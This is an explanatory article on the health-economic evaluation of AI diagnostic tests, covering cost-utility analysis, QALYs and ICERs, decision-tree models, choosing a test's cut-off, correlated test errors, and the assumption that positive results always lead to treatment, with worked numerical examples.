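# Health-economic evaluation of AI diagnostics: design, reporting standards and transfer between settings

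## What does a health-economic evaluation of a diagnostic test measure?

Health-economic evaluation compares ways of caring for patients by their costs and their effects on health. Health systems use it to decide what to pay for. Their budgets are limited, so money spent on a new test cannot be spent on nurses, drugs or another test, and the evaluation tries to establish whether the new test is worth what it displaces. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which technologies to adopt and publishes a manual of evaluation methods. The same methods apply to tests that use artificial intelligence (AI), such as software that checks mammograms for cancer or photographs of the retina for diabetic damage.

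Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2022), in the *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement*, define economic evaluations as comparisons of alternative courses of action in both costs and consequences. An evaluation that leaves out the alternative can mislead badly. Turner, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to the Main Types of Economic Evaluations*, imagine a new treatment that works less well and costs more than the one patients already get. Evaluated alone, it would still seem worth buying because its benefits outweigh its cost.

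The evaluation therefore measures the difference between the options. *Economic evaluation*, the UK government's guidance for makers of digital health products, gives the example of an existing product that detects 10 cases of type 2 diabetes and an extended version that detects 12 but costs £60,000 more. The existing product would have found 10 of those cases anyway, so the extra £60,000 pays for two more cases, at £30,000 each. Dividing it by all 12 cases would give £5,000 a case, which understates the cost of each additional case.

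### Types of evaluation

The types of evaluation differ mainly in how they count consequences. A **cost-effectiveness analysis** uses a single natural unit, such as cancers found or strokes avoided. A Shanghai study of eye screening for people with diabetes, *Artificial Intelligence in Community-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Screening in Urban China*, counted years without blindness. The figure was 9.83 years per person when human graders read the photographs and 9.80 when AI did.

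A **cost-utility analysis** measures health outcomes in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which combine length and quality of life and so allow comparisons across diseases. Sarker, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification*, used this method to evaluate an AI-based blood test that predicts which US veterans with diabetic kidney disease will get worse quickly. Many people, including these researchers, also call this type "cost-effectiveness analysis", which does little harm as long as the reader checks the unit of outcome.

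A **cost-minimisation analysis** assumes that the options are equally good for health and compares only their costs. An Oslo pilot, *A pilot cost-analysis study comparing AI-based EyeArt® and ophthalmologist assessment*, compared costs in this way. The result of such an analysis depends on the assumption of equal health, and Turner and colleagues consider this type of analysis appropriate only in rare circumstances.

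A **cost-consequence analysis** lists costs and several outcomes side by side and leaves the reader to weigh them. *Cost-consequence analysis of computer vision-based skin prick tests*, a Swiss study of software that reads allergy tests, uses this method on the grounds that its data were too thin for a more ambitious analysis. A **cost-benefit analysis** puts a money value on health outcomes, often based on what people say they would pay for them. Some authors also use that label for studies that only compare costs, which Husereau and colleagues advise against.

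A **budget impact analysis** estimates how adopting a test would change the payer's spending over the next few years. Sarker and colleagues ran one alongside their cost-utility analysis and estimated that testing 42,000 veterans would add about $56 million to spending over five years, nearly $47 million of it in the first year. The cost-utility analysis assesses whether the health gained is worth that much, but a test that is good value can still exceed the payer's budget for the year.

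### QALYs, ratios and thresholds

To calculate QALYs, an analyst multiplies the time a person spends in a state of health by a weight for that state, called a utility, where 1 is full health and 0 is death. Four years at a utility of 0.75 make three QALYs, as do three years in full health. Under NICE's methods, patients describe their own health, usually on a standard questionnaire called the EQ-5D, and analysts convert those descriptions into utilities using the preferences of a sample of the public.

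Suppose a new way of testing costs £600 more per patient than the current one and yields 0.03 more QALYs. Dividing the extra cost by the extra QALYs gives the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER), here £20,000 per QALY. To interpret the ratio, evaluators compare it with a cost-effectiveness threshold, the most that the health system will normally pay for one extra QALY. In principle, the threshold reflects the health that other patients lose when money is diverted from their care. Turner and colleagues warn that the thresholds commonly used in low- and middle-income countries are often not based on estimates of this loss, and reflect only an organisation's view of what a year of health should be worth.

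Net monetary benefit expresses the same information more conveniently. It is the health gain multiplied by the threshold, minus the extra cost, and a test is worth its cost if the result is above zero. At £25,000 per QALY, the lower of the two values NICE specifies in its manual for reporting results, the hypothetical test has a net monetary benefit of 0.03 × £25,000 − £600 = £150 per patient.

Differences in QALYs are often tiny in real evaluations. In Sarker and colleagues' model, the AI test added $1,317 in costs and 0.0113 QALYs per veteran over five years. That health gain equals about four days of full health. The ICER was $116,349 per QALY. At their threshold of $150,000 per QALY, the net monetary benefit is roughly $380 per patient. At $100,000, it would be about −$190, which would reverse the recommendation.

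If one option costs less and yields more health than another, it dominates the other, and no threshold is needed to choose between them. In a Swedish model-based analysis of AI-assisted mammography, Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI support would save €59,320 and add 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women. They also reported an ICER of −5,506, which is best ignored because an option that costs more and does harm also has a negative ratio. Net monetary benefit does not have this ambiguity.

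In the Shanghai study, AI cost less than human graders ($3,182.50 per person against $3,265.40) but gave slightly worse health outcomes (6.748 QALYs against 6.753). The study reported that human graders dominated AI, but this is a trade-off, not dominance in the usual sense. On these rounded figures, AI saved between about $14,000 and $21,000 for each QALY given up, and whether that is acceptable depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold.

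Three choices by the analyst can change all these numbers. The first is **perspective**, which determines whose costs count. If a scan costs the health service £40 and the patient loses £60 in wages and pays £10 for the train, the scan costs £40 from the health service's perspective and £110 from society's. NICE normally takes the perspective of the NHS and publicly funded social care, and excludes lost productivity.

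The **time horizon** is the period over which the analyst counts costs and effects. Van der Pol, Rojas Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Health-Economic Analyses of Diagnostics*, often found studies of tests whose horizon ended with the diagnostic process. A horizon that short includes the price of the test but misses most of the effects the test was meant to produce. They recommend following costs and effects for as long as in a study of the subsequent treatment.

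**Discounting** gives less weight to costs and health effects the later they occur. NICE discounts both at 3.5% a year, so £1,000 in ten years' time counts as £709 today, and one QALY counts as 0.71. A QALY thirty years away counts as 0.36. Discounting particularly lowers the estimated value of screening, because the costs come first and much of the health benefit comes decades later.

### Accuracy, and why most positives can be false

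A test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. To work out how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease, one also needs the pre-test probability, which is the chance of disease before the result is known. Across a tested group, this equals the prevalence, the share of the group who have the disease.

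Take a test with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and give it to 1,000 people of whom 1% are ill.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test negative | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 108 people with a positive result, 9 are ill, or one in twelve. The test is as accurate as stated, but there are so many more healthy people than ill people that the tenth it wrongly flags outnumber the nine tenths of ill people it detects. If the same test is given to 1,000 people of whom 300 are ill, it flags 270 ill people and 70 healthy people, so about four in five positive results are correct.

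Differences of this size are common. Van der Pol and colleagues note that disease is more likely among hospital patients than in a general practitioner's waiting room, because practitioners refer only some patients and don't choose them at random. Results also differ by age in the Swedish mammography model. For AI-assisted screening, the model uses inputs in which 3.5% of women aged 40 to 54 are recalled for further examination and cancer is found at 0.32% of screens, so about one recall in eleven leads to a cancer diagnosis. For women aged 55 to 74, the figures are 2.5% and 0.86%, or about one in three. Each recall costs €371 in the model, whether or not cancer is found.

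### Why tests are a special case

A diagnostic test provides information, which cannot treat a patient the way a drug does. Snowsill states in *Modelling the cost-effectiveness of diagnostic tests* that a test has no clinical utility or economic value if it does not change how clinicians manage the patient. For example, if a new system detects a disease two years earlier but doctors can do nothing until symptoms appear, accuracy and spending both increase, but the QALY gain is roughly zero.

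According to NICE's manual, most of a test's effects come from the treatment or prevention that follows. NICE also recognises that the knowledge a test provides can have some direct benefit, and that the testing itself can cause direct harm, such as through radiation from a scan.

The evaluation of the kidney test shows how much the result depends on that next step. In the main analysis, only veterans whom the test classified as high risk received more intensive care, which consisted of a newer drug, extra clinic visits and advice on diet. Sarker and colleagues then extended this care to patients at moderate risk, under both the AI test and the existing method. The ICER rose from $116,349 to $192,930 per QALY, although the blood test and its $1,050 price were unchanged.

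In the Swedish model, the entire net saving came from cancer care. AI support saved radiologists 11,810 readings per 1,000 women over the whole screening programme, worth €20,703, but the software licence cost €20,840. Cancer care cost less because AI-assisted screening finds more cancers in the model (0.61% of screens against 0.51%), and the model assumes that cancers found at screening are at an earlier stage than those that surface between rounds. The savings therefore depend on AI finding more cancers, but the trial that supplied the detection rates concluded only that AI-assisted reading was non-inferior, meaning not unacceptably worse.

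The decision that follows a test also depends on why anyone ordered it. Van der Pol and colleagues separate three purposes:

- **Screening** looks for disease in a defined population of people who have no symptoms or are unaware of them. The health system has to decide whom to invite and how often, and since most of those invited are well, false alarms make up much of the cost.
- **Diagnosis** looks for the cause of a problem in a patient who has come for help. The alternative is whatever the clinician would otherwise do, which may be another test, treatment on suspicion, or waiting.
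- **Monitoring** repeats a measurement over time, for example to see whether a treatment works. The choices concern how often to measure and what change in the reading should prompt a change in care.

The same test may serve all three purposes, but a finding that it is good value for one does not apply to the others. Some tests serve none of these purposes. In the kidney study, for example, the veterans had already been diagnosed, and the AI predicted how fast they would decline, which is prognosis.

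### Conduct guidance, reporting checklists and appraisal tools

This literature includes three kinds of document that look similar but have different purposes. Guidance on conduct, such as NICE's manual, explains how to carry out an evaluation. A reporting checklist sets out what authors should disclose about the evaluation they carried out, and CHEERS 2022 is the general one for health economics. An appraisal tool, such as the one in NICE's *The guidelines manual*, helps readers judge whether the methods were sound.

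The time horizon shows how standards for conduct, reporting and appraisal differ. NICE's guidance on conduct calls for a horizon long enough to reflect all important differences in costs or outcomes. Under CHEERS 2022, authors state which horizon they used and why it is appropriate. The appraisal checklist has the reader answer yes, partly or no to whether the horizon was long enough. A study that follows patients for one month, states this clearly and gives a reason meets the reporting standard but may still be useless for a decision about cancer screening.

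The International Decision Support Initiative's reference case and van der Pol and colleagues' recommendations cover both the conduct and the reporting of evaluations. CHEERS covers only reporting, though people often treat it as guidance on conduct too. Husereau and colleagues cite a sample of 50 articles that referred to the original 2013 version, only 42% of which used it appropriately. They strongly discourage adding up its items into a score, since nobody has validated one.

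A reporting checklist can miss an error in a model's inputs, as Sarker and colleagues' paper shows. Its input table gives the overall share of patients whose kidneys will decline fast as 0.766, so an assessor could tick that item as reported. But the paper also describes a scenario in which the share is one half and says this roughly doubles the true risk, which is impossible if the share starts at 0.766. The printed figure is almost certainly the share of patients who will *not* decline fast, and anyone who rebuilt the model from the table would get the prevalence backwards.

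## How does a model turn test accuracy into costs and health?

Researchers usually know how accurate a test is long before they know how it affects patients' health. End-to-end studies, which follow people from the test through treatment to their final health, are rare. Analysts therefore use linked evidence, taking accuracy from one set of studies and treatment effects from another and combining them in a model. The model is usually a decision tree, a diagram that branches at each uncertain event and has a cost and a health outcome at the end of each path. For each option, analysts weight every path's cost and QALYs by the path's probability, then sum the costs and QALYs separately to get the average of each per patient. They then compare these averages across the options.

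### Building the tree

The tree in Snowsill's tutorial first splits patients by whether they have the disease, using the pre-test probability. It then splits each group by test result, using sensitivity for people who are ill and specificity for people who are well. This gives four outcomes: true positives (ill and flagged), false negatives (ill and missed), false positives (well but flagged) and true negatives (well and cleared).

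The model splits patients first by whether they have the disease and then by test result. This order fits the evidence because accuracy studies report sensitivity and specificity, which are measured separately in people with and without the disease. A patient's later health also depends on true disease status as well as the test result. A clinic could not sort patients in this order, because it uses the test to find out who has the disease. When the analyst compares two tests, only the second split changes.

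A tree can also put the test result before the disease, which is the order of events in the clinic. Rautenberg, Gerritsen and Downes (2020), in *Health Economic Decision Tree Models of Diagnostics for Dummies*, work through both versions and show that they give the same results if the analyst builds them correctly. The test-first tree needs predictive values, such as the share of positive results that are correct. These change with prevalence, so the disease-first tree is safer when the data come from another setting.

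Analysts then assign costs and QALYs to each of the four outcomes. Data may exist for patients with correct results, but analysts mostly have to make assumptions about patients with incorrect ones. They commonly assume that a false positive leads to some unnecessary care, but that doctors soon notice the mistake and the patient's health does not suffer. Snowsill advises questioning this assumption if the disease is rare and false positives are numerous, or if the treatment is risky. The assumption may also be wrong when another disease is causing the symptoms and gets worse while doctors treat the wrong one.

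Some models include the price of a test but leave out its accuracy. Rautenberg and colleagues cite a review of 30 evaluations of cancer diagnostics in which this was true of 18 models. They compare the omission to modelling a drug without considering whether it works.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a hospital scans 10,000 people, 5% of whom have a disease. Without AI support, its readers have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. With AI support, their sensitivity rises to 88% and their specificity falls to 88%.

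| Outcome | Readers alone | Readers with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 400 | 440 | +40 |
| Ill and missed | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Well but flagged | 950 | 1,140 | +190 |
| Well and cleared | 8,550 | 8,360 | −190 |

The AI costs £5 a scan. Each extra true positive adds 0.5 QALYs and £2,000 in treatment costs. Each extra false positive leads to £300 of further examinations and a loss of 0.001 QALYs, or about nine hours of full health.

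- **Extra cost:** £50,000 for the software, £80,000 for treatment and £57,000 for false alarms, which makes £187,000.
- **Extra health:** 20 QALYs from the cases found, minus 0.19 from the false alarms, which makes 19.81.
- **ICER:** £187,000 ÷ 19.81, or about £9,440 per QALY.

The service would be worth buying at £25,000 per QALY, because its incremental net monetary benefit would be £308,250, or about £31 for each person scanned. The software accounts for just over a quarter of the extra cost, so negotiating its price would affect the result less than one might expect.

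The result depends most on the gain of 0.5 QALYs per case found, which an accuracy study cannot measure. If the gain were less than about 0.19 QALYs, the service would no longer be worth its cost at this threshold. The harm from a false alarm matters much less, since it would have to reach about 0.066 QALYs, or 24 days of full health, to reverse the recommendation. The example also makes two assumptions that are often wrong: that every flagged patient comes back and gets the right care, and that the hospital pays per scan with no fixed licence fee.

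### Choosing the operating point

An AI system that reads scans usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a case counts as positive. With a lower cut-off, the system detects more disease but also raises more false alarms. Sensitivity and specificity therefore depend partly on this choice, and the decision tree can help in choosing a good cut-off.

Moving the cut-off cannot change who is ill. It can only turn missed cases into found ones and correct all-clears into false alarms, or the reverse. Write ΔNB(D+) for the net benefit of finding a case that the test would otherwise miss, and ΔNB(D−) for the net benefit of clearing a healthy person whom it would otherwise flag. With π for the prevalence and θ for the cut-off, Snowsill's best cut-off is the value of θ that maximises:

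ΔNB(D+) · π · sens(θ) + ΔNB(D−) · (1 − π) · spec(θ)

In the running example, at £25,000 per QALY, finding a case is worth 0.5 × £25,000 − £2,000 = £10,500. Avoiding a false alarm is worth 0.001 × £25,000 + £300 = £325. Finding one case is therefore worth as much as avoiding about 32 false alarms.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same choice as a picture. It plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, for every possible cut-off. At the best cut-off, a tiny move in either direction gains nothing, so the derivative of the expression above is zero:

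ΔNB(D+) · π · sens′(θ) + ΔNB(D−) · (1 − π) · spec′(θ) = 0

Any fall in specificity is an equal rise in the false positive rate. Replacing spec′(θ) accordingly and rearranging gives the slope of the ROC curve at the best point:

slope = [(1 − π) ÷ π] × [ΔNB(D−) ÷ ΔNB(D+)]

For the running example this is 19 × (325 ÷ 10,500), or about 0.59. A typical ROC curve is steep at strict cut-offs and flattens as the cut-off falls, so the hospital should keep lowering the cut-off as long as each extra percentage point of false positives adds at least 0.59 of a point of sensitivity. The £5 fee is not in the formula because it is the same at every cut-off. It affects whether the hospital should buy the software, but not which cut-off it should use.

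The best threshold for calling a test positive depends heavily on prevalence. The US National Academies' appendix *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* gives an example in which finding a slow-growing cancer early adds half a year of life and a false positive takes away a twentieth of a year. If 10% of those screened have the cancer, the best threshold is where the test's ROC curve has a slope of 0.90, which gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 17%. If only 1% have it, the best slope is 9.9, and the same test then has a sensitivity of 42% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it misses more than half the cancers.

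Developers often have no figures for costs and benefits, and can instead choose the cut-off that maximises the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) describes an AI system that detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram. Its developers used the index to choose a cut-off of 0.45, which they fixed before testing the system on outside data to guard against inflated results. But the index gives a percentage point of specificity the same weight as a point of sensitivity. On a smooth ROC curve, that puts the cut-off where the slope is 1. At a prevalence of 5%, this is the right choice only if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and at 1% only if it is 99 times as bad.

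If the score is well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of people with a score of 10% are ill, the rule simplifies to flagging anyone whose risk is above ΔNB(D−) ÷ [ΔNB(D−) + ΔNB(D+)]. In the running example, this is 325 ÷ 10,825, or 3%. Prevalence is not in the formula because a calibrated score already accounts for it. Decision curve analysis, which *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes as the main method of assessing clinical utility, uses the same logic. It plots a model's net benefit over a range of such risk thresholds, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. The heart study's developers also ran a decision curve analysis, for thresholds from 5% to 16%. A 5% threshold amounts to counting a missed case as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 16% threshold as about 5 times as bad.

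Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence*, measured how much the cut-off matters for one AI system that grades photographs of the retina. They varied the probability the system needed to assign each grade, which gave 1,100 pairs of sensitivity and specificity from 251,535 people with diabetes in a Chinese screening programme, and ran every pair through a 30-year model. The most accurate setting had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%. The most cost-effective setting had a sensitivity of 96.3% and a specificity of 80.4%. It cost $14.8 million more and yielded 839 more QALYs, at about $17,700 each.

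The study's threshold was $30,828 per QALY, three times China's GDP per person, which is generous. At one times GDP per person, the best setting moves most of the way back, to a sensitivity of about 94.4% and a specificity of about 86.3%. The average cost was $17,700 per QALY, but the cost rose steeply with sensitivity. On the study's figures, the last step, from a sensitivity of 95.8% to 96.3%, cost about $29,400 per QALY. The three most sensitive of the cost-effective settings all had a net monetary benefit of about $11 million, so a programme that picked the second or third best would have lost very little. Net benefit typically changes little near a smooth optimum, which is reassuring for hospitals with only rough cost estimates.

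Snowsill applied the formula to fetal fibronectin, a protein whose level helps predict whether a woman with symptoms of early labour will soon give birth. In an assessment for NICE, analysts had compared cut-offs of 10, 50, 200 and 500 nanograms per millilitre (ng/ml). Sensitivity fell from 95.7% at the lowest cut-off to 42.0% at the highest, while specificity rose from 42.3% to 95.7%. Snowsill fitted smooth curves to the accuracy data and found the best cut-off at 98.5 ng/ml, where the curves give a sensitivity of 79% and a specificity of 78%.

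The accepted manuscript almost certainly has two weights the wrong way round here. It gives the weight on sensitivity, ΔNB(D+) · π, as about 1,340 and the weight on specificity, ΔNB(D−) · (1 − π), as about 1,040. Those values put the optimum near 55 ng/ml, while exchanging them gives 98.5 ng/ml. The exchanged weights also fit the costs and QALYs that NICE published for women at 30 weeks of pregnancy, if a QALY is worth £20,000. With 3% of women giving birth within a week, they imply that a correct all-clear is worth about £1,380, close to the £1,325 cost of the hospital stay it avoids.

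### Combining tests

Many patients have more than one test, and AI often works alongside a human reader. Multiplying accuracy figures from separate studies of each test gives the right combined figure only if the tests make their mistakes independently, and tests that look at the same thing seldom do. For example, if two tests each wrongly flag 10% of healthy people, multiplying gives 1% who are positive on both, but the true share will be higher if the tests tend to flag the same people.

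Snowsill shows the size of the error with simulated patients who have two measurable characteristics, comparable to systolic and diastolic blood pressure. Patients are ill if the two together exceed a limit. Tests 1 and 2 measure the first characteristic, but Test 1 has a stricter cut-off. Test 3 measures the second characteristic. Test 1 alone has a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 89%. The table compares the accuracy of three test combinations, calculated from the figures in the tutorial, with the accuracy expected from simple multiplication.

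| A patient counts as positive if | Sensitivity and specificity predicted by multiplying | Sensitivity and specificity in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 are both positive | 66% and 96% | 71% and 89% |
| Tests 1 and 3 are both positive | 54% and 98% | 49% and 99.8% |
| Test 1 or Test 3 is positive | 93% and 76% | 98% and 75% |

In the simulation, requiring a positive Test 2 as well removes almost none of Test 1's false positives, because practically everyone above the stricter cut-off is also above the looser one. Multiplying the two tests' accuracy figures gives a reduction of two thirds, and a hospital that relied on that result would pay for a second test that did almost nothing. Test 3 adds new information, but multiplying its accuracy is still wrong. A healthy person with a high value on the first characteristic must have a low value on the second, so Test 3 is negative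 for nearly all of Test 1's false positives.

The same thing happens with real patients. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, looked at 1,309 people with symptoms who twice had a stool test for bowel cancer. A single test had a sensitivity of 90.0% and a specificity of 90.1%. If the two tests were independent, counting a patient as positive if either test was positive would raise sensitivity to 99.0% and lower specificity to 81.1%. In the data, sensitivity stayed at 90.0% and specificity fell to 86.4%, because the second test found no further cancers and produced 48 more false positives. Only ten of the patients had cancer, so the sensitivity is very uncertain, but a model that assumed independence would have included a benefit from the repeat test that did not appear in the data.

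The errors of human and AI readers are also correlated. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) describes a French study in which either a radiologist or an AI system read mammograms first and another radiologist read them second. The second reader missed the cancer in 4% of readings where the first had found it (13 of 316) and in 62% where the first had missed it (32 of 52). The second reader also flagged 51% of the healthy breasts that the first had wrongly flagged, compared with 6% of those that the first had cleared.

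Part of this dependence arises because some cancers are hard for any reader to see. The second readers could also see the first reader's marks, which probably influenced them and added to the dependence. Whatever the cause, an analyst can't work out the accuracy of a reader with AI from the accuracy of each alone. The 88% sensitivity in the running example has to come from a study of readers who used the software.

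The best remedy is to measure the second test's accuracy separately for each result on the first test. An economic model in *Non-invasive diagnosis of deep vein thrombosis from ultrasound imaging with machine learning* does this for specificity but not for sensitivity. Patients with a suspected clot in a deep vein first get a risk score based on their symptoms and history, and then a blood test. The model gives the blood test a specificity of 52% in patients with a low score and 34% in those with a high one, but the same sensitivity in both groups. Where no such data exist, Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of correlations between the tests. For the repeat stool test, a moderate correlation of 0.5 gives a sensitivity of 94.5%, roughly halfway between the observed figure and the one that assumes independence.

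Analysts often make no allowance for dependence between tests. Shinkins, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence synthesis to inform model-based cost-effectiveness evaluations of diagnostic tests*, reviewed 22 British assessments and found that most of those with several tests ignored it. Rautenberg and colleagues cite a later review of 55 studies, 32% of which considered it.

### When the average misleads

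A decision tree with one prevalence, one sensitivity and one set of benefits describes an average patient. Snowsill built a spreadsheet model in which a test seems cost-effective for such a patient but is not cost-effective in either of the two subgroups that make up the population. A population's total benefit is the sum of its subgroups' benefits, so the result for the average patient is wrong, and the error comes from multiplying averages.

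Suppose that half the people tested are old and half are young, and that the test makes no mistakes. Among the old, 18% have the disease and gain 0.1 QALYs each when it is found. Among the young, 2% have it and gain 0.9 QALYs each. The gain per person tested is 0.018 QALYs in both groups, which is worth £450 at £25,000 per QALY. If the test costs £600, it isn't worth buying for either group.

An analyst who ignores age would use the average prevalence, 10%, and might use the midpoint of the two benefits, 0.5 QALYs. Multiplying them gives 0.05 QALYs per person, worth £1,250, so the test seems good value. This is wrong because it gives both groups' benefits equal weight, although nine in ten cases are in old people. Weighting by cases gives an average benefit of 0.18 QALYs, which corrects the result.

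This error is easy to make when prevalence comes from one study and benefit from another. According to Snowsill, an analyst can ignore differences in pre-test probability only if their causes don't affect the test's accuracy or what happens to patients afterwards. A cause such as age is unlikely to meet this condition.

If one accuracy study has recorded the details of every participant, the analyst can use a patient-level analysis instead of averages. The analyst forecasts each participant's costs and QALYs with a correct and an incorrect diagnosis, then uses the forecast that matches the result of each test. Snowsill's example is Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises the risk of cancer. Younger cancer patients are more likely to have the syndrome and have more to gain from lifelong prevention, and the tumour tests for it are more specific in them. A patient-level analysis accounts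 for these connections even if the analyst hasn't noticed them. It needs a reference standard, the best available check on who has the condition. If that is too costly or invasive to give to everyone, researchers can give it to all participants with a positive result and a random sample of the rest.

### When a tree is the wrong model

A decision tree of this kind assigns all true positives the same later costs and health outcomes, whichever test found them. Snowsill therefore considers trees ideal for a new test that doesn't change the timing of care or the care pathway. If the test's main advantage is speed, a tree doesn't capture that benefit.

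A stroke patient's recovery depends heavily on how soon treatment starts, so two routes to the same diagnosis can lead to different health outcomes. Some strokes come from a clot and others from bleeding in the brain, and the treatments differ, so doctors need a brain scan first. In England, an ambulance takes the patient to the nearest stroke unit. If the scan then shows that a surgeon should remove a clot and the unit cannot do it, the patient has to travel again to a larger centre. An alternative is to put a scanner in the ambulance and decide at the scene.

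Snowsill expects that an evaluation of these ambulances would use **discrete event simulation**. The computer creates patients one at a time and gives each a sequence of timed events, such as the onset of symptoms, the scan, the transfer and the operation. Because patients share scanners and staff, the simulation can include queues, and the analyst can make outcomes depend on the length of delays. This matters for AI systems that sort scans by urgency. Software that moves a suspected stroke to the top of a radiologist's list may improve recovery by speeding up treatment, even if it changes no diagnoses, but a four-outcome tree would count that benefit as zero.

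When screening is repeated every year or two, disease can develop between rounds, so analysts often use a **Markov model**, which moves a group of people between a few health states in equal steps of time. Wang and colleagues combined one with a decision tree. Their five states were diabetes without eye disease serious enough for referral, untreated serious eye disease, treated serious eye disease, blindness and death. Each year, the tree determined who was referred and treated, and 7% of those without serious disease developed it. In a model like this, a false negative may delay detection by only a year, because the next round can find the disease. A decision tree alone, like the one in the running example, treats a missed case as never found.

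That second chance may find fewer of the missed cases than a standard Markov model predicts. In such a model, what happens next depends only on a person's current state, not on how they got there. If the analyst applies the same sensitivity every year, someone whose disease the AI missed last year is as likely to be found this year as anyone else with the disease. In practice, the same software analysing much the same retina may well miss the same damage again, as the repeated stool test did with its one missed cancer. To allow for this, the analyst has to add separate states for people with missed disease, or simulate patients one by one and record each person's earlier results.

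## What happens between a test result and a healthier patient?

In the running example, readers with AI support flag 40 more ill people, and the model counts each of them as treated and gaining half a QALY. An accuracy study can provide evidence only for the flagging. For a flagged patient to gain that half a QALY, a doctor has to believe the result and recommend treatment, the patient has to accept the treatment and be able to get it, and it has to work as well for these patients as it did for those in the trials. If any of these steps fails for some patients, a model that leaves it out overstates the benefit.

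### End-to-end studies and linked evidence

An end-to-end study measures final health directly, so it needs fewer assumptions about the steps in between. The *Guidelines for preparing assessments for the Medical Services Advisory Committee* (2021), from the Australian committee that assesses medical services for public funding, count a study as end-to-end evidence only if the test results influenced treatment, or if it has enough groups to show whether following the results made a difference. Recording how patients with positive and negative results later fared is not enough, because a test can predict people's health without improving it.

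MSAC prefers trials that randomly assign patients to the new test or the existing one. Without random assignment, people who turn up for a test may differ from people who don't, and the difference can look like an effect of testing.

Even randomised trials of tests are often too small to detect a difference in health. In the running example, AI support adds 230 flagged people per 10,000 scanned, so nearly everyone in a trial would get the same care with or without it, and the few who benefit would barely change the average outcome. Some trials recruit mainly high-risk patients, which makes the disease more common in the trial than in practice. In others, the protocol sets the treatment for each test result, so the trial can't show what doctors would choose.

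Linked evidence is sometimes a better choice than a new trial. *Evidence Synthesis and Linkage for Modelling the Cost-Effectiveness of Diagnostic Tests* (Shinkins, Allen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a test that identifies which patients with an irregular heartbeat should take a blood thinner. Many studies have already shown that blood thinners prevent strokes in such patients, so a new trial that waited for strokes to happen would be hard to justify. It also mentions an evaluation of prostate cancer testing with 32 feasible combinations of tests, all of which can be compared in a model, while a trial could compare only a few.

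Snowsill notes that some health technology assessment (HTA) bodies, which formally review technologies to inform coverage decisions, do not accept linked evidence. The approach requires patients treated because of the new test's results to be similar to those in the treatment trials. If the test finds a different kind of patient, Shinkins and colleagues consider an end-to-end study necessary.

### From the result to the treatment

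MSAC's guidelines divide a test's effect on care into three steps: a change in **diagnostic thinking** (how the doctor interprets the result), a change in **recommended management** (what the doctor then proposes), and a change in **actual management** (the care the patient receives).

At each step, a test result can fail to change a patient's treatment. A doctor may not trust the result, or may trust it but advise against treatment because the patient is frail. The patient may refuse treatment, or live too far from a hospital that offers it. Shinkins and colleagues cite a randomised trial in patients with suspected pneumonia on ventilators. A negative result on the new test was a reliable sign that a patient didn't need antibiotics, but prescribing stayed high. A model built on the test's accuracy would have included antibiotic savings that never happened. A later section covers how doctors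 respond to advice from AI.

Data on the third step are the most useful, because plans and recommendations may not be carried out. In the most common type of study, however, doctors give a treatment plan before they see the test result, and researchers compare it with what the doctors plan or do afterwards. This design works only for a test added to existing ones, not for a replacement, because the "before" plan would have to be based on the old test and the "after" plan on the new one alone. Doctors may also take less care over the first plan if they know another result is coming, which could make the test seem more influential than it is.

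For a test that should improve health, MSAC advises assessors to start with the evidence on patient management. The committee sometimes accepts an assumption instead of data, for instance when earlier diagnosis of a serious disease is very likely to mean earlier treatment. It is stricter about monitoring, because doctors often hesitate to withdraw a cancer drug when a scan shows it has stopped working but they have little else to offer. Trials with firm rules for stopping treatment can't show how often doctors hesitate in ordinary care.

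The last link is the effect of treatment on health. Assessors have to establish whether an effective treatment exists, whether the evidence for it applies to the patients the new test selects, and what happens to people the test misclassifies. People with false positives may suffer the harms of treatment without the benefit, and people with false negatives may be treated late or never. A more specific test creates value mainly by sparing healthy people unnecessary care, so its evaluation needs evidence on how much harm that care does. Trials of the treatment in ill people may not provide that evidence.

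### When models assume that everyone gets treated

Shinkins and colleagues reviewed ten guidelines from HTA bodies in Europe, North America and Australia. Only the Australian and British bodies advised on how to connect test results to treatment and its effects, and the Australian advice was much more detailed.

They then examined four cost-effectiveness models of blood tests for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Doctors use these tests to diagnose heart attacks. All four models assumed that every patient with a positive result gets treatment and every patient with a negative result goes home, and none cited data to support this. One model made a partial exception by assuming that a perfect second test caught false positives before treatment began.

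The running example makes the same assumption. If only 24 of the 40 extra true positives (60%) get treatment, and the other 16 add no costs or QALYs, treatment costs £48,000 instead of £80,000, and the total extra cost falls from £187,000 to £155,000. The extra health falls to 24 × 0.5 − 0.19 = 11.81 QALYs, so the ICER rises from about £9,440 to about £13,120 per QALY.

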